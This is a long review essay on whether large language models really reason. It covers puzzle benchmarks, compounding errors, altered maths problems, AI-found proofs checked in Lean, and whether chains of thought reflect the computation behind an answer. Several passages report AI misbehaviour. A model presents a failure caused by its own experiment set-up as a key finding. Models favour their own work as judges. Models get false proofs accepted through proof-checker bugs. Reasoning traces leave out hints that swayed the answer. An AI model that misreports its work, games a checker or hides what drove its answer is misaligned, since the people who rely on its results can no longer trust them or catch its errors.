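Critics suggested that the models already knew the famous Hanoi algorithm, so the revised paper repeated the test on Checker Jumping and again found that supplying the algorithm didn't help. But the algorithm supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries every possible slide and jump and backs up from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has most of the work to do. The Hanoi version is the better test of following a procedure, and its result suggests that the models failed to carry out the moves correctly, whether or not they knew the method.

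### Output limits and short programs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and was largely written by Claude Opus. It argued that the models failed at Hanoi because of the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would take some 82,000 tokens. An early version assumed that the models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, which put the limit at about seven disks, close to where they failed. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the error.

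The corrected figures leave most of the collapse unexplained, because listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,500 tokens. Lawsen therefore argued that the models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move comes much earlier, typically around move 100 with ten disks and around move 40 with eight. Saving space would not explain a wrong move at that point. Shojaee and colleagues also dropped all Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, so output limits can explain little of what remains.

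*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether long answers were the main problem by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asking for only the next few moves. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from four disks on, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. This replicated Apple's Hanoi result on another company's model, though with only ten attempts per size. Starting from a half-finished position may also be harder than continuing one's own list, because the model has to work out how far along it is.

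Lawsen also argued that models can write a program to solve Hanoi. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did this with what he calls very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. He notes that he could afford only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence of reasoning. That is a fair objection to treating the program as proof of reasoning, but the program does show that the models had the method available in some form. They are therefore less likely to have failed at long lists because they didn't know what to do.

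Marcus, who welcomed the Apple study, concedes in Communications of the ACM that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He argues that people invented computers to do such tedious work, so a computer system ought to do better.

### The impossible river crossings

Lawsen's strongest objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. A boat for three can take at most five pairs across, but Apple had tested six or more pairs and counted every answer as a failure. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues answered that this doesn't affect their conclusion, because the models already fail with three pairs, which need just 11 crossings. Claude made its first mistake at about the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the models had seen few examples of this puzzle during training.

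Their reply holds for the models they tested, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results from Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable puzzles. It had little trouble when the boat held two, which is solvable only with two or three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably ferried 100 pairs across. That is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this takes everyone over in 197 crossings without separating an actor from their agent.

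Gemini had the most difficulty with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat for three. Few sequences of crossings solve these puzzles, and there is no simple pattern to repeat. River Crossing therefore tests search much more than Hanoi does, and the number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

Some newer models still have this difficulty. In April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reported that most of the models it tested often failed River Crossing at difficulty levels two to six, typically by misjudging which crossings were safe. Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate throughout.

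### How small errors add up

If a model gets each Hanoi move right with probability p, independently of the other moves, it solves the N-disk puzzle with probability p^(2^N − 1).

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0% | 2% | 66% |

A steady error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which is what p = 0.9933 would give. The same error rate predicts about 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine, and a 3% success rate will often produce no successes in 25 attempts. So a sharp drop at a certain size is weak evidence that a model's method stops working there.

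The formula holds only if errors are independent, and Apple's data cast doubt on that. If p were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same move on average in every long puzzle. Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, so puzzle size seems to affect even the early moves.

Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with a setting that always chooses the most probable token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. They concluded that random sampling was not the main cause. This setting removes sampling errors, but the most probable token can still be wrong on a small share of moves.

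### Errors that breed errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. When answering without a chain of thought, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

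They then replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. If errors were independent of earlier ones, the made-up mistakes would have had no effect. A likely reason is that LLMs learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so they tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes.

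Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem. The collapse Apple reported also affected reasoning models, so earlier errors causing later ones may not explain it. But Sinha and colleagues tested the models over separate turns, and the reasoning models never referred back to their earlier answers. A Hanoi solution is one long answer in which each move depends on the last, so an early mistake could still affect later moves.

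Sinha and colleagues also rearranged the compounding formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a given level s. The length is H = ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, a model that is right on 99% of steps can manage about 69 steps, and one that is right on 99.9% can manage about 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

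They measured how many numbers a model could add up in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Hanoi may be harder, though, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that Apple's researchers mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. The Apple researchers, Shojaee and colleagues, count carrying out logical steps as part of reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means. It matters more which ability is weak, because a model that knows the method but makes mistakes applying it can use a calculator or a program.

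Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also looked at execution in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models for the first c moves of a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order to prevent the models from reciting a memorised solution, and supplied a rule for choosing which disk to move. On move n, the solver writes n in binary and finds the last 1. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

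Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. A constant, independent error rate fitted their data badly, so they proposed that small errors in how the network weighs earlier tokens build up over a long text until one tips the model into a wrong answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise level r and the number of plausible wrong answers. When the second number is 2, the formula becomes:

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

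Under this formula, a model that completes 100 moves correctly 98% of the time would succeed 63% of the time over 200 moves and 22% over 400. If its errors were independent, it would still succeed 96% of the time over 200 moves and 93% over 400. The formula fit most of the eight tasks well but failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. Many curves with two adjustable numbers can fit a decline in accuracy, so the result makes accumulating noise a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it.

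### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used an LLM to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They called gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, separately for every move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The prompt left out all earlier moves, so the model wasn't continuing from a long list of its own mistakes.

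For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same. Then the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 has almost no chance of completing a million moves without error if it answers only once per move. If it answers repeatedly and accepts a move only when one answer leads by two votes, the chance rises to about 35%, and with a three-vote lead it rises to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so even a much longer task would need only slightly more votes per move.

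Voting works badly when the model makes the same mistake every time, and some errors were of this kind. More moves had two wrong answers in a row than would be expected if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

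The run shows that compounding errors need not stop a system built around an LLM. It is weaker evidence about the LLM itself. The model worked out each new position, but the prompt supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program counted the votes and passed the winning position to the next call. The method also needs a task that can be divided into small steps, and at each step the model must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Hanoi meets both conditions. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how to find such a division automatically, and for much office work it isn't obvious what the steps would be.

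### Newer models

Later models do better on the original puzzles. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini increasingly large Hanoi puzzles and asked for the shortest solutions. It solved 73% on its own and 91% with their planning agents. They dispute the claim that LLMs cannot get past six disks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at block stacking, and that its chains of thought keep growing in proportion to the length of the task. The drop in reasoning length that Apple saw may therefore have been specific to the models of early 2025.

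Even so, accuracy collapses on some long calculations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested two frontier models from 2026, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8. Each task has a hidden rule that turns a row of zeros and ones into a single 0 or 1. The rule is a list of clauses, and each clause that holds flips the result. The model gets the first part of the list and 32 worked examples, and has to find the next clause. It must first work out how the known clauses affect each example and cancel their effect, which takes about 2,000 small checks when there are 127 known clauses.

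| Known clauses | Sol 5.6 | Opus 4.8 | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Random guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts. Four of Sol's six failures with code and 255 clauses were server errors. Koplow and colleagues tested only three sizes, so they cannot tell where accuracy collapses between 15 and 127 clauses, or whether it falls gradually.

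The models evidently could work out what to compute, because they wrote correct programs for it, but they could not carry out a computation that long themselves. Letting a model run code fixes this when the steps can be written as a program. Sinha and colleagues point out that many steps in real tasks are too vague to program, so the model has to carry them out itself.

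## Mathematics: altered school problems and machine-checked proofs

Someone who knows how to solve a school maths problem can solve it again with different numbers. In 2024, researchers at Apple tested whether LLMs could do the same. They started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 new versions of each. In a separate test, they added a clause that looks relevant but has no effect on the answer. An invented problem shows the kinds of change they made:

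| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ana picks 40 apples on Friday and twice as many on Saturday. How many does she have? | 120 |
| New name | Omar picks 40 apples on Friday and twice as many on Saturday. How many does he have? | 120 |
| New number | Ana picks 35 apples on Friday and twice as many on Saturday. How many does she have? | 105 |
| Irrelevant clause | Ana picks 40 apples on Friday and twice as many on Saturday, but five of Saturday's are small. How many does she have? | 120 |

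A model that treats every number as something to add or subtract might answer 115 to the last one.

Each of the 25 models took 50 tests of 100 altered questions. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing names affected scores less than changing numbers, and scores fell further when the problems had more steps. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than they typically did on the altered ones. Irrelevant clauses lowered scores the most, by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that LLMs cannot reason logically and instead try to copy the reasoning steps in their training data.

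### How much of this was chance

The spread between tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone could produce gaps of this size. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Over 50 tests, its best and worst scores would typically be about 18 points apart, more than the gaps of 12 and 15 points. The expected gap is smaller if some questions are much easier for the model than others, so chance may not explain the whole spread.

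It still shows that the models were inconsistent. They got some versions of a problem right and others wrong, even though every version required the same steps. Random sampling did not cause this, because the models always chose the most probable token.

The lower scores on altered questions are harder to attribute to chance. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse on the originals, at least 21 of 25 would do better only about once in 2,000 trials. But the models all answered the same 100 originals, and if those were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would score higher on them. Contamination, the other obvious explanation, fits the differences between models better, because harder questions should have lowered the scores of Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o and the small Llama 3 8B, but only Gemma's dropped by a fair amount and the other two barely changed.

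Chance cannot explain a drop of 65%. A model might reasonably take the clause as a hint, because school problems rarely mention a number that doesn't matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to rule this out by putting solved examples with similar irrelevant information in the prompt, and the models still struggled.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, with o1-preview among the newest. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question could still affect models' answers in 2025, but school arithmetic is now far too easy to tell the best models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. This leaves little doubt that the model can do difficult mathematics, but it is only indirect evidence about whether irrelevant clauses would mislead it, since a test with carefully worded questions would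 not reveal that weakness.

### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Each solved five of the six problems. Marcus and Ernest Davis, quoted in Quanta Magazine, wrote that even very successful mathematicians might list such a medal on their CVs for the rest of their lives.

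GSM8K answers are graded only on the final number, which a model can get right by a wrong method. Olympiad contestants have to write proofs, and graders deduct points for gaps and invalid steps. The contest also uses new problems every year, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. A gold-medal score is therefore evidence that a model's written steps are valid as well as its answers, though those steps may not match the computation inside the network.

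Research problems are harder to grade because nobody has a reference solution. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten such problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

Three months later, OpenAI (2026) announced its solution to the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the solution took a straightforward query to a chatbot, and experts called the method "clever" and "elegant".

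By the autumn, results were arriving faster than mathematicians could read them. In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that they sometimes predict infinite speed. On 6 October, the company released 372 results. In November, Anthropic and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who has followed these results closely on his blog, writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, perhaps the best-known open problem in his field.

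### Waves that focus

OpenAI's October proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows how far such results can go beyond earlier human work. A wave can converge on a point and become very intense there, as light does behind a lens. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that extreme focusing is always brief, so the wave is usually much less concentrated than at its peak.

Several other problems depend on this one, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that it must still have the same dimension as the space around it. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which implies the Kakeya conjecture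 in every dimension.

*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a news report from the Chinese site DoNews, describes the key step in the proof as a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a computer-checked version the next day. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to make sense of them.

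### Predicting a quantum computer

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009. It concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. If a quantum computer looks T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. So an ordinary computer can imitate it by estimating the polynomial's value from a few bits.

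PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, illustrates this with four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer that can read only one bit should read x₄.

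The conjecture is that some bit is always influential unless the polynomial is nearly constant. More exactly, if a polynomial has degree d, variance v and values between 0 and 1, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. If this is true, the ordinary computer could repeatedly read the most influential bit and simplify the polynomial until its value hardly depends on the remaining bits. For most strings, the number of bits it reads would grow at most like a fixed power of T, so quantum computers would have no exponential advantage on such questions unless the string has some rare pattern.

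PSI found the proof with its own research system, which ran several instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and later improved the result twice while working on related problems. The proof builds on ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. PSI has not described the system in enough detail to separate its contribution from the model's. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know what role the system played.

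He did not yet understand the proof when he wrote this, but said he believed it because the proof checker Lean had accepted it and human experts had gone through it. The experts included Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August and later wrote an exposition of the full proof.

### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even looks like this:

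```
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by omega
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if a and b both leave remainder 0 when divided by 2, so does their sum. `omega` calls a standard procedure that builds proofs for simple arithmetic. A research theorem may need thousands of lines in its place. A small program, the kernel, then checks every step against the rules of logic. It applies the same rules to a mathematician's proof and an LLM's, so the author's reputation and past mistakes don't affect the result.

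If the kernel works correctly, an accepted statement follows from its definitions and Lean's axioms. But Lean does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. If a typing error turned `hb` into the assumption that a leaves remainder 1, the two assumptions would contradict each other, and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion. People still have to check what the formal statement says, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) points out about another of OpenAI's October results. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof, particularly for a famous conjecture that mathematicians have already stated precisely.

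A paper can also claim more than its authors have formalised. On 4 December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres, which have the same overall shape as the ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof that one such sphere exists, while the papers claim there are infinitely many. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

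The kernel can have bugs. In the sceptical blog post *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer says that such bugs have already let LLMs get false proofs accepted as valid. The bugs seem to be rare, and Scientific American wrote that Lean's acceptance of the Navier–Stokes result "all but guarantees its correctness".

A proof that Lean accepts can still be unreadable. Dana Moshkovitz has spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem concerning which optimisation tasks are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI's October release included a proof with a Lean certificate. The next day, her husband, Aaronson (2026), published texts in *The Mathocalypse* in which she called the paper impossible to read without help from AI.

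### Many attempts and one checker

A checked proof shows that one attempt succeeded, but it carries no information about how many others failed. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
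| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A generator that fails 99 times out of 100 can therefore be part of a very reliable system, if there is enough computing time for 1,000 attempts. With a checker, the right answer has to appear only once, whereas the voting method that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one.

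The formula overestimates success on hard problems, because attempts by the same model are rarely independent. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time on half of the problems in a set and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 1%, but it will never solve more than 50% of the problems, however many attempts it makes.

The checker also has to be very accurate when the generator is almost always wrong. If a share q of the generator's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of those and a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is q / (q + (1 − q)f). With q and f both at 1%, only about half of the accepted answers are right, and more attempts don't raise that share.

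We cannot estimate q from published proofs alone, because we also need to know how many problems and attempts were behind them. The 372 results of October, for example, are all successes. Aaronson was surprised not to find his own conjecture in that release, because he assumed that OpenAI had tried it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes one failure. He set GPT-5.5 to work on a problem he had partly solved in 2016, and it made little progress. About a month later, OpenAI sent round a full proof that started from where his paper had left off. Yuen used a public model weaker than OpenAI's internal one, and probably far less computing power, so his experience is little evidence of the internal model's failure rate. But it shows how much the result can depend on the model and the effort put into it.

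### Work that only people can check

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests models on tasks its staff do, such as analysing data, designing graphics and planning research. They grade the output by hand against the standard they would apply to a colleague. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks.

None of the six models in the November round met the standard on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports an average of 82% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. These percentages are the share of grading criteria that the work met, not the chance that a piece of work is acceptable. A report that meets 82% of the criteria still has to be revised.

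The October round shows what kind of mistakes remain. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program could have confirmed that the code ran and the percentages were right, but noticing that the finding came from the set-up takes someone who understands the experiment's purpose.

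Running the model 100 times would not solve this, because a person would have to read 100 reports. The model cannot easily check the reports itself either. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and a checker with that bias would accept many answers it should reject.

### Is mathematics the easiest case?

Kruer argues that pure mathematics is the best possible case for AI agents. The theorem is already an exact specification, mathematicians have examined it for decades, and Lean's designers built it to resist false proofs. In most jobs, someone would have to write the specification first, and few people know both the subject and how to specify things precisely. His example is processor design, where he says a typical project has about three times as many engineers for specification and validation as for design. Human review is the alternative, but people read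 slowly and even experts miss things.

The argument gives strong reason not to conclude that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also run an office, but weaker reason to conclude that models cannot reason. A checker can reject wrong proofs, but the model still has to find a right one. If a proof took 1,000 choices with ten plausible options each, there would be 10^1000 candidates, and no computer could try more than a negligible share of them. The model therefore has to make valid proofs vastly more likely than blind search would, which is much of what people mean by mathematical ability. Human mathematicians also had the exact statements for decades without finding the proofs. At the Olympiad, the models' proofs had to convince human graders, and the unit distance result came from a single plain query.

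Kruer also claims that models do well only on tasks close to their training tasks. Scores by subject give this limited support. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on Epoch's scales, while Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering with 167. The models' strengths differ, as one would expect if training priorities matter. But programs can check much of the work in both subjects, so the comparison doesn't show how well either model does without a checker.

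Tests with human judges are more relevant, and models are improving on them. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, from architecture to video, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of these projects than their predecessors did. Epoch has dropped basic chart-making from its own test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

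## Whether the written steps do the reasoning

Olympiad graders and the proof checker Lean have confirmed that LLMs can write valid proofs. But a valid proof does not show that the model reached its answer through the written steps. It could have computed the answer internally first and then written steps that lead to it.

### What extra steps make possible

LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that passes every token through a fixed number of layers. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the prompt lists a series of swaps. A person follows the ball one swap at a time, so a longer list takes more steps. A transformer that answers immediately has the same number of layers for 10 swaps as for 10,000.

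Computer scientists have proved that such a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Tracking the ball through arbitrarily long lists of swaps is outside TC⁰, assuming a widely believed conjecture. But if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, each new token requires only one small update.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. Let CoT(t) be the problems a transformer can solve with t written steps, and TIME(t) those an ordinary computer, modelled as a Turing machine, can solve in about t steps. For an input of length n, and ignoring logarithmic factors, they proved that:

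TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The first part holds because each token can record one step of the Turing machine, and the transformer can retrieve from earlier tokens what the machine last wrote in a given place. The second part holds because generating each new token requires processing all earlier ones, so simulating t tokens takes about t² steps.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
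|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| About n | All tasks that track a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n³ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves that transformers can solve more problems with even slightly more steps. For example, they can solve some problems with n² steps but not with n^1.9.

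The constructions assume idealised transformers whose numerical precision grows with the length of the text, and whose attention heads each give equal weight to some tokens and none to the rest. More importantly, the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist for each problem. It doesn't show that training would find them, or that one set of weights could solve every problem. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

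The theorem also does not require the steps to be readable. Later tokens must be able to use the information in earlier ones, but that information could be in a code no person would understand.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether the meaning of the written steps matters. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace logged each cell as A*, a standard search algorithm, added it to its list of cells to explore or finished with it. A program could therefore check every line of a trace that the model wrote.

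They then trained other models on the same mazes and paths but paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. They also trained some models on paths alone.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Solved, no traces | Solved, correct traces | Solved, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
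| Random walls | Caves | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, yet they usually did at least as well as the models trained on correct ones. Valmeekam and colleagues report similar results from fine-tuning an existing 8-billion-parameter model.

It isn't clear why irrelevant traces help. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can't explain it, because it needs each token to record a useful step. The extra tokens might let the network do more parallel computation on the maze before it writes the path. Valmeekam and colleagues think the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning, since replacing only some of the traces lowered accuracy.

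The experiment shows that a model can benefit from traces without valid steps. It is weaker evidence that models with correct traces ignore them. When those models found a path, their traces were valid 97.7% of the time on loop-free mazes and 81.1% on mazes with random walls, even though a single bad line made a trace of more than a thousand tokens count as invalid. Testing whether the models used these traces would require changing a trace while the model was solving a maze.

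The link between steps and answers weakened on harder mazes. In a separate test on mazes where A* needed a longer trace than any in the training data, the model solved as few as 16.2%, and only about half of those solutions came with a valid trace.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the traces. On loop-free mazes, validity stayed at 97–98%. On mazes with random walls, training raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of right answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%, so the share of all mazes with both a right path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%. Kambhampati and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the reward usually depends only on the answer.

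### Steps unlike those in training

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that chains of thought imitate the training data and fail when a problem differs from it. The researchers trained models from scratch on two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the result of each.

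The models were right every time on combinations of operations they had seen. One group had seen every combination except the second operation applied twice. When tested on that combination, these models wrote the right intermediate steps but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. Another group had learned the two operations in one order and was tested on the reverse order. These models wrote the wrong steps but got every answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result.

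This is clear evidence that written steps and answers don't always match. It is weaker evidence about LLMs in general, because the models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and their training data contained only these letter puzzles. Training on only three combinations does little to teach a model the general idea of applying one operation after another. Adding the missing combination as about 0.015% of the data usually fixed the failure.

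Zhao and colleagues partly answer the objection about model size by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which showed similar trends. Both are still far smaller than frontier models, and narrow fine-tuning can weaken abilities a model already had.

They also support their argument with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + (a term that shrinks with more data)

Here B is the largest possible error, and Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the test problems differ from the training ones. The theorem sets only an upper limit on error, which guarantees good results when Δ is small but doesn't predict bad ones when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches ½, the limit is at least B, so the theorem allows anything from perfect answers to complete failure and is compatible with AI proofs of long-open problems.

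### Hints that models leave out

A chain of thought is faithful if it includes what influenced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain mentions it. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found chains that left out such influences.

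*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the chain of thought with the answer shown to the user in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
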